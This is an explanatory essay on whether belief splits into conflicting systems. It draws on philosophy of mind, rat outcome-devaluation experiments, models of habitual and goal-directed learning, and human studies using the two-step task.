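# Whether belief splits into conflicting systems, and what that means for saying what an agent believes

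## What belief is supposed to do, and what it would mean for it to split

Belief is the attitude of taking something to be true, and people constantly use it to explain what others say and do. This is hard when someone's words and actions conflict. For example, a smoker says, sincerely and without pressure, that smoking will harm her, and a minute later she lights a cigarette. Her words suggest that she believes smoking is harmful, but her behavior suggests that either she doesn't believe it or the belief has surprisingly little effect on what she does. Philosophers have long argued over such cases. Research on learning has added another reason to worry about them, because brains and some machines appear to evaluate the same action in more than one way. Perhaps "belief" names several things that usually agree.

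Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states. For example, someone might say that Sydney walked to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one in it. Philosophers disagree about how much this practice commits its users to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) distinguishes a heavy-duty reading from a light-duty one. On the heavy-duty reading, someone who explains Sydney's walk this way is claiming that two inner states, a belief and a desire, caused it. On the light-duty reading, they are using a convenient method for predicting what Sydney will do and take no stand on what is inside her head. Findings about the brain threaten the heavy-duty reading much more directly than the light-duty one.

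### The roles of belief

Functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, say what a belief is by listing the jobs it does. The usual list has four entries and carries the name of the philosopher Brian Loar, who published his account in 1981:

- **Inference.** Someone who believes Q, and believes that if Q then P, will typically come to believe P when she thinks about it.
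- **Perception.** Someone who looks at a red shirt in good light will typically come to believe that it is red.
- **Action.** Someone who believes that doing A would bring about E, who wants E and has no overriding contrary desire, will typically form an intention to do A.
- **Assertion.** Someone who believes P will typically say so, when conditions favour sincere speech.

Jenson (2015), in *The Belief Illusion*, credits all four to Loar. The wording comes from Eric Schwitzgebel, who presents the list more cautiously in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), as a rough summary of what philosophers have often taken to be characteristic of belief. He adds that Loar stressed perception and action over inference and assertion. Anyone who puts action first will be quicker to discount what the smoker says.

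Beliefs arise through perception and inference, and they lead to action and assertion. We can therefore find out what somebody believes by watching what she does or listening to what she says. Jenson holds that these are the only objective ways now available to detect belief.

The assertion role and the action role can support different conclusions about what one person believes. People with Capgras delusion say that an identical-looking impostor has replaced a relative or close friend. Yet a man who says this about his wife may go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find his wife. He believes she has been replaced if we go by the assertion role, but seems not to if we go by the action role, assuming he wants her back. The standard diagnostic manual of psychiatry classes delusions as beliefs, but some philosophers reject this classification because delusions connect so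 poorly with behaviour.

The smoker is a weaker case than she first appears. The action role makes an exception for overriding desires, and a craving for nicotine is a clear example of one. She may believe that smoking harms her and want to stay healthy, but want the cigarette more. The assertion role also makes an exception, for people who have reason to hide what they believe. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had every reason to keep quiet, and his silence was no evidence that he approved of them. So before treating a mismatch between word and deed as a disagreement between the two tests, one has to rule out that a strong desire explains the deed or that caution explains the words.

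### The unity assumption

If the tests still disagree after such checks, whether that is a puzzle depends on the unity assumption, which Frankish named and attacked in *Mind and Supermind*. This is the assumption that beliefs form a single kind of state, which guides both speech and action. Everyone allows that beliefs can be conscious or not, and active or merely stored, but theorists have generally treated these as variants of one underlying thing. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich drew the idea as a diagram of the mind with one "belief box", which perception and inference fill and a decision-making system draws on to produce behaviour. A lasting disagreement between what the smoker says and what she does needs much more explanation if a single store supplies both than if there are two stores.

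Frankish gives a reason to doubt that belief is a single kind of mental state. People use folk psychology to predict each other and have little need to classify mental states precisely, so they would group two kinds of state under one concept if the two were similar enough for daily purposes. Something like this happened with memory. Psychologists kept the ordinary word but now distinguish short-term, long-term, episodic and procedural memory, each with its own properties. Frankish expects the same to happen with belief. He distinguishes a basic strand of belief, which is non-conscious, non-verbal and a matter of degree, from a conscious strand, which is all-or-nothing and often involves language. On his account, the conscious strand exists only by virtue of the basic one, so the two are levels of a single mind and do not ordinarily compete for control.

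Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, tested whether ordinary people share the assumption in three studies with 1,843 adults in the United States. In their running example, Jane and Jack both believe that a Republican will win the next election. Jane believes it because of research she has read, and it informs her forecasts about markets. Jack believes it because of what the belief means to his political identity and his friends. Participants treated these as different kinds of believing, and drew different predictions about the believer's values and behaviour, even when the content and the believer's level of certainty were the same.

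This result is awkward for philosophers who attribute the unity assumption to common sense. It helps less with the smoker, because participants distinguished beliefs that track the truth from beliefs that signal loyalty or manage emotion, and her belief that smoking is harmful looks like a clear case of the first kind. Vesga and colleagues also grant that how people think about belief is logically independent of how belief works, so their result supports a real division in the mind only indirectly.

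### Three theories of what a belief is

Most philosophers of mind hold some version of representationalism, on which a belief is an inner representation with a causal role. Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for days, and then mentions it when a video about molluscs comes on. The stored representation caused the remark. Jerry Fodor took such representations to be sentences in an inner language of thought, while others have compared them to maps. To count as a belief, a representation must be available for reasoning and planning as well as stored. For a representationalist, the smoker's case therefore raises the question of what she has stored and when she uses it. She may retrieve "smoking will harm me" when a friend asks but not when a colleague holds out a packet. She might also have stored a second representation with the opposite content. There is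 in principle a fact about what she has stored, even if nobody can yet determine it.

Dispositionalists think that to believe something is to have the dispositions typical of that belief, whatever the inner machinery. If an alien named Rudolfo settled in the United States and became a tax lawyer and a football fan, it would seem right to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knew what was inside his head. Older versions of the view counted only outward behaviour and faced a well-known objection. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also dislikes getting wet, so no list of behaviours can define the belief without mentioning other mental states. Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, does not try to define belief by behaviour alone and includes dispositions to feel and to think. The smoker has many of the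 dispositions typical of believing that smoking is harmful. She would be astonished to learn that it was safe, and she would warn her daughter off it, but in other respects she does not live like someone who believes it is harmful. When sincere judgement and conduct diverge far enough, Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, calls the case "in-between", meaning that it is not quite right to say either that the person believes the thing or that she doesn't.

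Interpretationism, the view of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, also starts from patterns in behaviour, but takes the perspective of an observer trying to make sense of them. Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, stocks up on provisions and makes certain phone calls. Attributing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming makes sense of these actions together, and according to Dennett, having the belief is just fitting such a pattern. He accepts that a good enough chess program would therefore have beliefs. He and Davidson also accept that two incompatible interpretations may fit equally well, in which case there is no fact about which is correct. Since the interpreter looks for the most rational reading, she avoids attributing contradictory beliefs to anyone for as long as she can. In the smoker's case she can easily avoid it by attributing a belief that smoking is harmful and a strong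 craving.

Dispositionalists still have to say which dispositions matter most, and they disagree about the smoker. Intellectualists hold that sincere assent settles what someone believes. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* opens with a parent who assents, inwardly and with confidence, to the claim that his children's happiness is far more important than their academic success. If he is delighted by good marks but barely notices how the children feel, does he believe what he assents to? *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* considers cases where people's unreflective conduct conflicts with what they say and consciously judge, and recommends an account of belief based on action. On a strict version of that account, the smoker's sincerity would count for little. But her smoking alone doesn't show what she believes, because it also depends on what she wants.

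### Four kinds of conflict

The phrases "she doesn't really believe it" and "part of her believes it and part of her doesn't" are loose and cover at least four conditions. Here p stands for "smoking will harm me".

1. **Contradictory beliefs.** She believes p, and she also believes not-p. There are two beliefs, each of which could be true by itself.
2. **Belief in a contradiction.** She believes "p and not-p". There is one belief, and it cannot be true.
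3. **Changing her mind.** She believes p at breakfast and not-p at the bar, and never both at once.
4. **Override.** She believes p throughout, and a desire, value or habit determines what she does.

People most easily confuse holding two contradictory beliefs with believing their conjunction. Moving from the first to the second takes an inference, which a person may never make. Someone who considers p only in the doctor's surgery and not-p only at parties has no occasion to combine them. Even if she does consider them together, the role of belief in inference does not lead her to believe the contradiction. In Schwitzgebel's wording, reflection typically produces a new belief in somebody who is not already committed to its falsity, and nearly everyone is committed to the falsity of "smoking will harm me and it will not". She is more likely to give up one of the two beliefs. So contradictory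 beliefs may be a fairly ordinary failing even if belief in an open contradiction is close to unintelligible.

Betting prices can distinguish contradictory beliefs from belief in a contradiction, a change of mind, and override. On a standard measure, a person's degree of belief in p is the most she would pay for a ticket that is worth $1 if p is true and nothing otherwise. If the smoker had contradictory beliefs, she would pay 90 cents for a ticket on p and, on the same occasion, 90 cents for a ticket on not-p. The pair costs $1.80 and returns exactly $1, so she loses 80 cents whether or not p is true. If she believed a contradiction, she would pay 90 cents for a single ticket that pays only if p and not-p are both true, and it is hard to imagine anyone doing that. If she changed her mind overnight, she might also end up with both tickets, one bought on Monday and one on Tuesday, but on Tuesday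 she would sell Monday's for about ten cents. In a case of override, she would pay 90 cents for p and ten for not-p whether or not she was holding a cigarette.

The test has a weakness. Schwitzgebel warns that confidence, betting and belief are not related in a straightforward way, and placing a bet is a deliberate act, much more like answering a question than reaching for a packet. If something other than deliberation moves her hand when she reaches, we might learn nothing about it from her bets, even if they were perfectly consistent, so we also need other evidence.

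Whether someone has changed their mind depends on what they believed at different times. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, defends the view that degrees of belief may be highly sensitive to context. His example is someone who professes that death is not bad and then trembles when death seems near. The smoker's confidence that smoking will harm her might likewise drop when she opens the packet. An experimenter could check by asking her then. If she says while lighting up that the cigarette will harm her, and is as sure of it as she was at breakfast, a shift in her reported confidence does not explain why she smokes it.

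One can test for override by changing the smoker's desire while leaving her evidence alone. If a nicotine patch eases her craving and she stops smoking without changing her estimate of the danger, then the craving was responsible. If habit were responsible, she might keep lighting up at her desk for a while even after cigarettes had begun to taste foul. It is also possible that her belief plays no part when she lights up, which would not mean that it conflicts with another belief. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025) argues that earlier psychological theories have not accounted for when a particular belief influences behaviour.

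To show that someone has contradictory beliefs, one needs evidence that the belief that not-p has effects of its own. If a smoker also believed at some level that smoking was harmless, that belief should affect her other judgments and actions. She might blame a cough on the weather without hesitation, or see no reason to keep cigarettes from her daughter. The belief should also respond to evidence, so a scan showing damage to her lungs should weaken it. A craving implies none of this. Jenson objects that crediting someone with both beliefs makes her harder to explain and predict. This is a fair objection to the bare claim that she believes p and believes not-p, since that claim fits whatever she does next. The ascription is useful only when it comes with a statement of which belief governs which situations.

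### Reward, value and prediction error

Override by a habit or a value calls for some measure of what an action is worth to an agent. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists share one. A reward is an outcome that a learner treats as good, expressed as a number; a bad outcome gets a negative number. The value of an action is the reward the learner expects from it, in the simplest case from the next outcome alone. The reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected, and the learner corrects the stored value by some fraction of that error. Suppose the smoker's stored value for a cigarette is 4, the next one delivers a reward of 10, and the fraction is one half:

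new value = 4 + ½ × (10 − 4) = 7

If the next cigarette delivers exactly 7, the error is zero and the value doesn't change. A reward below 7 would lower it. After thousands of cigarettes, the value may be high and very stable, whatever she has read about cancer.

The stored 7 has some features of a belief, since it amounts to a prediction, it can be wrong, and experience corrects it. Cognitive psychologists often discuss beliefs under the name "expectations", according to the entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. But a number attached to an action carries no information about lungs. It does not imply that smoking is harmless, so it cannot contradict her statement that smoking will harm her. If a high stored value makes her light up, it overrides her belief that p but is not a competing belief.

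Beliefs can also affect reward learning, the process that updates a person's values. Researchers can vary separately whether a cigarette contains nicotine and whether the smoker is told that it does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, citing a 2015 study by Gu and colleagues, reports that believing one is getting nicotine has a larger effect on craving, and on learning from reward prediction errors, than actually getting it. Two systems that influence each other may still be distinct, but evidence that they sometimes conflict has to be weighed alongside evidence that one affects the other.

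### What fractionation claims

Fractionation is the claim that what we call belief is several systems with different inputs, rules and effects. It denies the unity assumption. Everyone agrees that believing something involves many brain processes, but fractionation is a stronger claim, because several processes can produce a single belief. When a person looks at a red shirt, separate processes deal with its colour and its shape, and she ends up with one belief, that the shirt is red.

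For belief to split, two systems must at least give incompatible answers to the same question about the world, and each answer must do enough of what beliefs do to count as a belief. Each must also be able to influence behaviour independently of the other. If the brain merely averages the two answers and acts on the result, the agent has one estimate drawn from two sources. There is no agreement on how much is enough for an answer to count as a belief, and the three theories will set different standards. An interpretationist may be satisfied with a pattern in what the agent does, while a representationalist will want to know what the agent has stored and how it gets used.

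Fractionation also leaves open whether to keep the word "belief". Frankish would keep it and distinguish two kinds of belief, while Jenson would drop the category from cognitive science, a position known as eliminativism about belief.

The candidate systems with the longest experimental record come from research on reward. A model-free system stores an action's value based on past rewards, without representing what the action leads to. A model-based system calculates that value from a representation of the action's consequences and their current worth. One system can favor pressing a lever when the other does not, as experiments first showed clearly in rats.

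## Rats that keep working for food they no longer want

A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants food pellets and knows that pressing produces them, or because hundreds of rewarded presses have made the sight of the lever trigger the movement. Its behavior would look much the same either way, and early theorists of learning disagreed about which explanation is right. Edward Thorndike held that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response but is not part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman held that animals learn what their actions lead to. Drummond and Niv explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that a rat that has stopped wanting the food should press less if Tolman is right, but carry on pressing if Thorndike is.

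### The devaluation experiment

An outcome-devaluation experiment has three phases. First, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by injecting it with lithium chloride after it eats, which makes it feel ill. Finally, the experimenter returns the rat to the lever, which it can press freely but which no longer delivers food.

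If food did come, the rat would learn with each press that the lever now brings something nasty, and even a rat that had learned nothing about outcomes might slow down. With no food, devaluation can reduce pressing only if the rat combines two things it learned at different times: that pressing brings pellets, and that the pellets are bad.

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports two experiments of this kind. Rats pressed a lever for one food and received a second food whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and in strict alternation within each session in the second. One group then acquired an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group to the free food. Since both groups had learned to dislike a food, a general effect of illness could not explain a difference between them.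 In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less in the test than the control group did. Follow-up tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Adams reported in 1982 that longer training changes the result. After moderate training, rats press much less for devalued food, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Drummond and Niv give four daily sessions as an example of short training and fifteen as an example of extensive training. Psychologists call pressing "goal-directed" if it falls when the outcome loses its value and "habitual" if it doesn't.

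Brain damage can produce either pattern. Daw, Niv and Dayan reviewed results from several laboratories in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task fairly normally but never form the habit, so even after long training they press less once the food is devalued. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, keep pressing for devalued food even after only moderate training. So each kind of control can operate without the other. Damage to the infralimbic cortex makes habitual rats goal-directed again, which suggests that long training had not erased what they knew about the pellets.

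### Two ways to work out what a press is worth

After each press, a model-free learner corrects its stored value for pressing, Q, by the same rule as in the smoker's example:

Q ← Q + a(r − Q)

Here r is the reward that followed the press, r − Q is the reward prediction error, and a is the learning rate. Suppose a is 0.1 and every press earns a reward of 1. Starting from 0, Q rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. After thirty presses it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 0.96.

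A model-based learner instead calculates:

value of pressing = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its present value)

If a press always brings a pellet and a pellet is worth 1, the value of pressing is 1. If the experimenter then makes the pellet worthless, the model-based value becomes 1 × 0 = 0 as soon as the rat knows this. The stored value, Q, is still 0.96 because it changes only after a press, and the rat has not pressed since.

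Q falls during the test, to 0.86 after the first unrewarded press and about 0.33 after the tenth. Even a purely model-free rat would therefore slow down, so experimenters compare rats that no longer want their food with rats that still do, and neither group gets any during the test.

The thirty-press example is simpler than a typical experiment, in which pressing the lever only drops a pellet into a tray and the rat has to fetch it. A model-free learner handles this sequence by treating the stored value of the next step as if it were the reward. On the first rewarded trial, the value of going to the tray rises to 0.1, but the value of pressing stays at 0 because going to the tray had no stored value yet when the rat pressed. The value of pressing rises to 0.01 on the second trial and 0.028 on the third. A model-based learner learns much faster from the same experience, since anything it learns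 about the tray immediately affects the value it calculates for pressing the lever. But it has to do the calculation every time, and the amount of calculation grows with the number of steps and the number of possible outcomes at each step.

### Which value controls the action

If the brain contains both kinds of learner, something has to determine which value the rat acts on. Daw and colleagues propose a model in which each system keeps a probability distribution over the values a press might have, given the rat's experience so far. The rat uses the value from the less uncertain system, meaning the one whose distribution has the smaller variance, and the higher an action's value, the more likely the rat is to choose it. Uncertainty in this sense differs from risk. A lever that delivers food half the time is risky, but if the rat has learned that the chance is exactly one half, the value of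 pressing it is not uncertain.

The model-based system is more certain early on because it learns more from each trial. With practice, the model-free system catches up. Daw and colleagues also assume that every step of looking ahead adds some error, so the model-based system stays somewhat uncertain however long training lasts. In their simulations, this was enough for the stored value to take control of the lever press after long training. The model-based system kept control of going to the tray, which is one step closer to the food. It also kept control of both actions when the simulated animal could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, because the animal's experience was then divided between them. Real rats with two actions and two foods also stay goal-directed after extensive training.

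The proposal explains varied results with one principle, though Daw and colleagues aimed to explain only the qualitative pattern. Their account also relies on its assumption about errors in looking ahead to make the overtrained lever press habitual. The evidence about the tray was thin because the effect was statistically significant only when the experimenters pooled three groups of rats.

Better evidence that control can switch within a sequence comes from a 2005 experiment by Balleine and colleagues, which Drummond and Niv describe. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When the experimenters tested the rats after they were full, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. This is hard to explain with a single set of beliefs and desires. If the rats wanted the food, they should have pulled the chain, and if they didn't, they had no reason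 to press the lever. A change of mind between the lever and the chain could explain this only if it happened again and again.

Daw and colleagues reject the idea that the habitual system is impulsive and the other rational, because in their model both systems pursue the same end and differ only in how they estimate the way to it. That makes the conflict look more like a disagreement about facts than a struggle between reason and appetite. A separate question is whether both estimates are present at the same moment. Daw and colleagues predicted that recordings from each brain area would reflect the action favoured by that area's estimate, even while the other area controlled behaviour, but the monkey recordings available in 2005 were inconclusive. They also allowed that the brain might average the two values instead of choosing between them, and later experiments found signs of such mixing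 in people.

### When pressing is intentional

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out conditions for explaining an animal's action by a belief and a desire, which they defended against critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). The action must result from a belief that it causes access to some outcome and from a desire for that outcome. An experimenter can therefore test a rat that presses a lever for food in two ways. The rat should adjust its pressing when pressing no longer causes food (the belief criterion) and when it no longer wants the food (the desire criterion).

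An omission schedule, on which responding cancels the reward, shows how behaviour can fail the belief criterion. A pigeon that has learned that a small light signals food will peck at the light. If pecking now cancels the food, the light stops predicting food and the bird eventually stops pecking. The food then returns, and the bird starts pecking again. Heyes and Dickinson show one bird going through two full cycles in forty trials. Their critics Allen and Bekoff had suggested that such an animal might still believe that approaching brings food, because it gets food some of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the food comes when the bird holds back. A bird reasoning about causes would learn from this to keep holding back, but the pigeon goes back to pecking.

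A habitual lever press fails the desire criterion because the rat no longer wants the pellets, so a desire for them can't explain why it presses. Without that desire, the belief that pressing brings pellets gives the rat no reason to press. The rat may still have the belief, since the criteria only cover why an animal performs an action, and the infralimbic result suggests that the overtrained rat still has the information. If so, habit is overriding the belief.

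Heyes and Dickinson warn that an action can fail the test because the experimenter did not change what the animal wanted. Suppose a researcher makes rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting them to want sugar solution more. Their responding does not reflect the new need unless they have previously consumed both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this might mistake the failure for evidence that the rats were not acting intentionally.

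De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that associations between responses and outcomes can capture the belief-desire psychology of human decisions. A rat might therefore satisfy both of the test's criteria without anything like a sentence in its head.

### Whether a stored value is a belief

The stored 0.96 might be a belief that pressing brings reward, a desire to press, or neither. The case for belief is strongest in the model of Daw and colleagues, where the number is the estimated probability that pressing will eventually lead to reward. On that reading, it is false once the pellets have become worthless, and it contradicts the model-based value of 0.

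The value 0.96 could be a prediction of what a press will bring, or only an average of past payoffs, weighted towards recent ones. If it is an average, it remains accurate after the food has gone bad and contradicts nothing. The update rule fits both readings equally well, but the way the learner uses the number favours reading it as a prediction. The learner picks its next action by comparing stored values, and in a sequence it treats them as substitutes for rewards still to come. So the two systems seem to make incompatible predictions about what a press will bring.

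The stored value is hard to call a belief because it takes no part in inference. Finding out that the pellets cause illness can't change it, because nothing in it refers to pellets. In Drummond and Niv's example, a traveller hears that a road is blocked, but the stored value of the usual route home doesn't change until the traveller takes that route and runs into the obstruction. A person who stubbornly holds on to a belief can usually see that the evidence counts against it and tries to explain the evidence away, whereas nothing the rat learns away from the lever counts for or against the 0.96. Starzak and Newen write in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* that, on a widely shared view, beliefs are representations with propositional content, meaning content that one could state in a sentence. About the only sentence that could state the stored value is "Pressing is worthwhile", and the rat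 can't combine that with anything else it knows.

The stored value Q differs from a desire in that it can be mistaken. An unrewarded press lowers Q because Q was too high as an estimate. If someone wants a holiday and gets a week of rain, her expectation was false, but we wouldn't call her wish false. The stored value may still look like a desire, because it moves the rat by itself, whereas a belief that pressing brings food should move only a rat that wants the food. Stored values can also motivate new behaviour. Animals will learn a new response to obtain a signal that used to accompany food, and Daw and colleagues cite evidence that the signal can stay valuable to them after the food no longer is. This looks like wanting the signal for its own sake.

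The stored value is best described as neither a belief nor a desire, at least for a representationalist. Folk psychology separates beliefs from desires so that the same belief can lead to different actions. A rat that believes the lever gives pellets has a reason to press when it is hungry and none when the pellets make it ill. The stored value combines the prediction with the push to act, so it can't lead to different actions as the rat's desires change. An interpretationist could still say the rat believes pressing is worthwhile, since that belief predicts what it does at the lever. But she would also have to say what the rat thinks it gets by pressing, and the obvious answer is a food it now avoids. The rat experiments give strong evidence of two systems that control action, but much weaker evidence of two sets of beliefs.

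### Habits without values

There may not be a stored value at all. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, return to the older idea that a stimulus can trigger a habit directly, with no evaluation of what will follow. In their model, performing an action strengthens the habit whether or not the action pays. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives a simple version of the rule, in which H is the strength of a habit:

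H ← H + a(1 − H) for the action taken
H ← H + a(0 − H) for the action not taken

If H starts at 0 and a is 0.1, thirty presses take it to about 0.96, the same value as Q. The two rules agree here because every press earned a reward of 1. If only half the presses had earned a reward, Q would have settled around 0.5, while H would still have reached 0.96. Devaluing the pellets doesn't distinguish the two rules, since it changes neither number. But H reflects only how regularly the rat has pressed, so it is not even a candidate for a belief about what pressing brings.

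In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe how such a habit could outlast its usefulness. In their simulation, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon favours B, but the habit system keeps favouring A until the agent has chosen B consistently for a long time. They also note that studies of brain damage distinguish habits from goal-directed action fairly cleanly, whereas model-free and model-based calculations seem to use largely the same circuits. They conclude that both calculations may belong to goal-directed control, and that habit may be a separate system.

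They also discuss a proposal by Friston and colleagues that habits are "belief-free", where a belief is a probability estimate about something the agent can't directly observe. Suppose food is in either the left or the right arm of a maze, and a coloured cue shows which. An agent that represents its own uncertainty checks the cue first, while an agent without that representation goes straight to one arm and misses the food half the time. If the food then stays on one side for long enough, the first agent can stop checking the cue, and going straight to that side becomes a habit.

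*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, a 2026 modelling study, gives the repetition account some support: it finds evidence that people learn habitual sequences of actions through repetition only. Dopamine's role is harder for the account to explain. Depriving the dorsolateral striatum of dopamine prevents rats from forming habits, and Drummond and Niv report that dopamine carries reward prediction errors there. A rule that ignores reward doesn't explain why habits should need that signal, though dopamine may have some other function in forming them.

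### The search for overtrained habits in people

Drummond and Niv give the familiar example of someone who has moved house and, while chatting, takes the turning to their old address. Researchers have found it surprisingly difficult to produce a habit like this in the laboratory.

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks when patterns appeared on a screen. Sixteen trained for one day and 15 for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

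de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures to produce habits by extra training, with at least 24 people per group. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had six training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. Students with more training were no more likely to go on pressing the pedal for the safe wrist. Two of the other experiments repeated Tricomi's task and also found no effect of training.

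Two more teams, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, repeated that task with the same result. But most people in both training groups did not adjust their pressing after devaluation, so both teams proposed that the task creates habits within a single day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest that these people were acting on ordinary desires. Someone who is full may still want a snack for later, and knows nobody will make her eat it now. The team therefore replaced the snacks with money, so that responding for the devalued outcome meant a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habitual behaviour than one, and most students adjusted their responses. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. When the team reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies, habit-like pressing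 again depended on how well the devaluation had worked. Treating such pressing as habit is the same kind of mistake that Heyes and Dickinson warned about with thirsty rats.

A different test did not reveal overtrained habits either. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) reversed the relation between response and reward, so that responding prevented the reward. Laboratory training may be too short to form habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) points out that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, and presents a task designed to induce habits through longer training.

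Habits may also be present but quickly suppressed. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those with more practice were more biased towards the practised responses when they answered within about half a second to a second. When they took 2.5 to 3 seconds, the bias was mostly gone. But time pressure doesn't reveal habits in every task. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) reports different results for devaluation and for relearning which response goes with which signal, although separate groups did the two tasks.

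A bias that disappears within three seconds might explain why a smoker reaches for the packet, but not why she finishes the cigarette, unless years of smoking produce a much stronger habit than any laboratory has trained.

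## People choosing in a two-stage gambling task

Overtraining experiments test whether a habit has replaced a plan, but a habit and a plan could also influence the same choice. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a gambling game designed to detect this. In the game, usually called the two-step task, someone who repeats whatever paid off will sometimes choose differently from someone who works out what is likely to pay next. Psychologists have since used the task widely to measure how much people plan.

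### One round of the game

On each round the player first picks one of two symbols, A or B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. These chances never change. Each screen offers two more options, and each of these four options has its own chance of paying out money. The payout chances drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning. Participants knew in advance that each symbol led mainly to one screen, but they had to discover which screen went with which symbol.

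Suppose a player picks A, lands on the blue screen by the rare route, chooses an option there and wins. Before this round she had a value of 0.5 for both symbols and for all four options, and her learning rate is 0.4. If she is a model-free learner who credits the win directly to her first choice, her new values are:

A = 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7
B = 0.5

She will probably pick A again. A model-based learner uses the win to update the blue option, which rises from 0.5 to 0.7. She then works out the value of each symbol from the best option on each screen:

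A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56
B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

She will probably switch to B, because B leads to the blue screen more often. Here is what each learner tends to do after picking A:

| Route | Result | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Win | Repeats A | Repeats A |
| Common | No win | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Rare | Win | Repeats A | Switches to B |
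| Rare | No win | Switches to B | Repeats A |

The learners differ only after a rare route, so those rounds tell the experimenter which kind of learning a player is using.

### A mixture in the choices and in the brain

Seventeen adults played 201 rounds each while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts. But the effect also depended on the route, which makes sense only if they were using some knowledge of the game's structure. Of the 17 players, 14 showed a clear effect of winning, 10 showed a clear dependence on the route, and 7 showed both. Players also tended to repeat their first choice whether or not they had won, as they would if performing an action made it more habitual.

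Daw and colleagues then fitted a model in which each player runs both kinds of learning and chooses by a weighted average:

value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

The median w was 0.39, so the model-free value had a weight of 0.61. The middle half of the participants had a w between 0.29 and 0.59. With the median weight, the player in the example values A at about 0.65 and B at about 0.55. She will usually pick A again, although planning alone favours B. Across the group, this mixed model fit the choices better than a model of either kind of learning alone.

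The fit does not show that two systems compete for control in each choice, because the brain might average the two values before acting. The model also held each player's weight constant across all 201 rounds, so someone who planned on some rounds and repeated earlier choices on others could look like someone who mixed the two on every round.

In the brain recordings, activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, reflected both model-free and model-based values, and it was more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based. This activity rises and falls with reward prediction errors, which neuroscientists had generally taken to come from a model-free learner. Such a learner doesn't use information about routes, so the activity should not have depended on routes, even in people whose choices did. Daw and colleagues concluded that their results challenge the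 idea of a separate model-free learner.

This is hard to reconcile with the rat results, in which damage to one brain area leaves the other kind of control working. Daw and colleagues suggest that planning may help train the stored values. The two systems would then exchange information during learning, but each could still run alone if the other were damaged. They also warn that the scanner signal has several causes and can't be equated with dopamine. Critics have since argued that flaws in the analysis probably produced the mixed signal, and that no model-free prediction errors appear in the ventral striatum when better methods are used. On either interpretation, there is little evidence for a purely model-free learner in this region of the human brain.

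### Whether the players understood the game

The case for a mixture assumes that people understand the task. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare describe how they came to doubt this by accident. While studying habits with a task of this kind, they found that rewards sometimes had a negative effect on people's choices that neither kind of learning could explain. They decided that the participants must have misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a reason for the rare routes. In one version, the symbols were magic carpets. Each carpet normally flew to its own mountain, but strong winds sometimes forced it to land on the other one.

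*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020) reports that people given the new, more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little if any simple model-free influence. The sample was small. A 2018 poster on the experiment lists 45 people, divided between the carpet story and a second story about spaceships.

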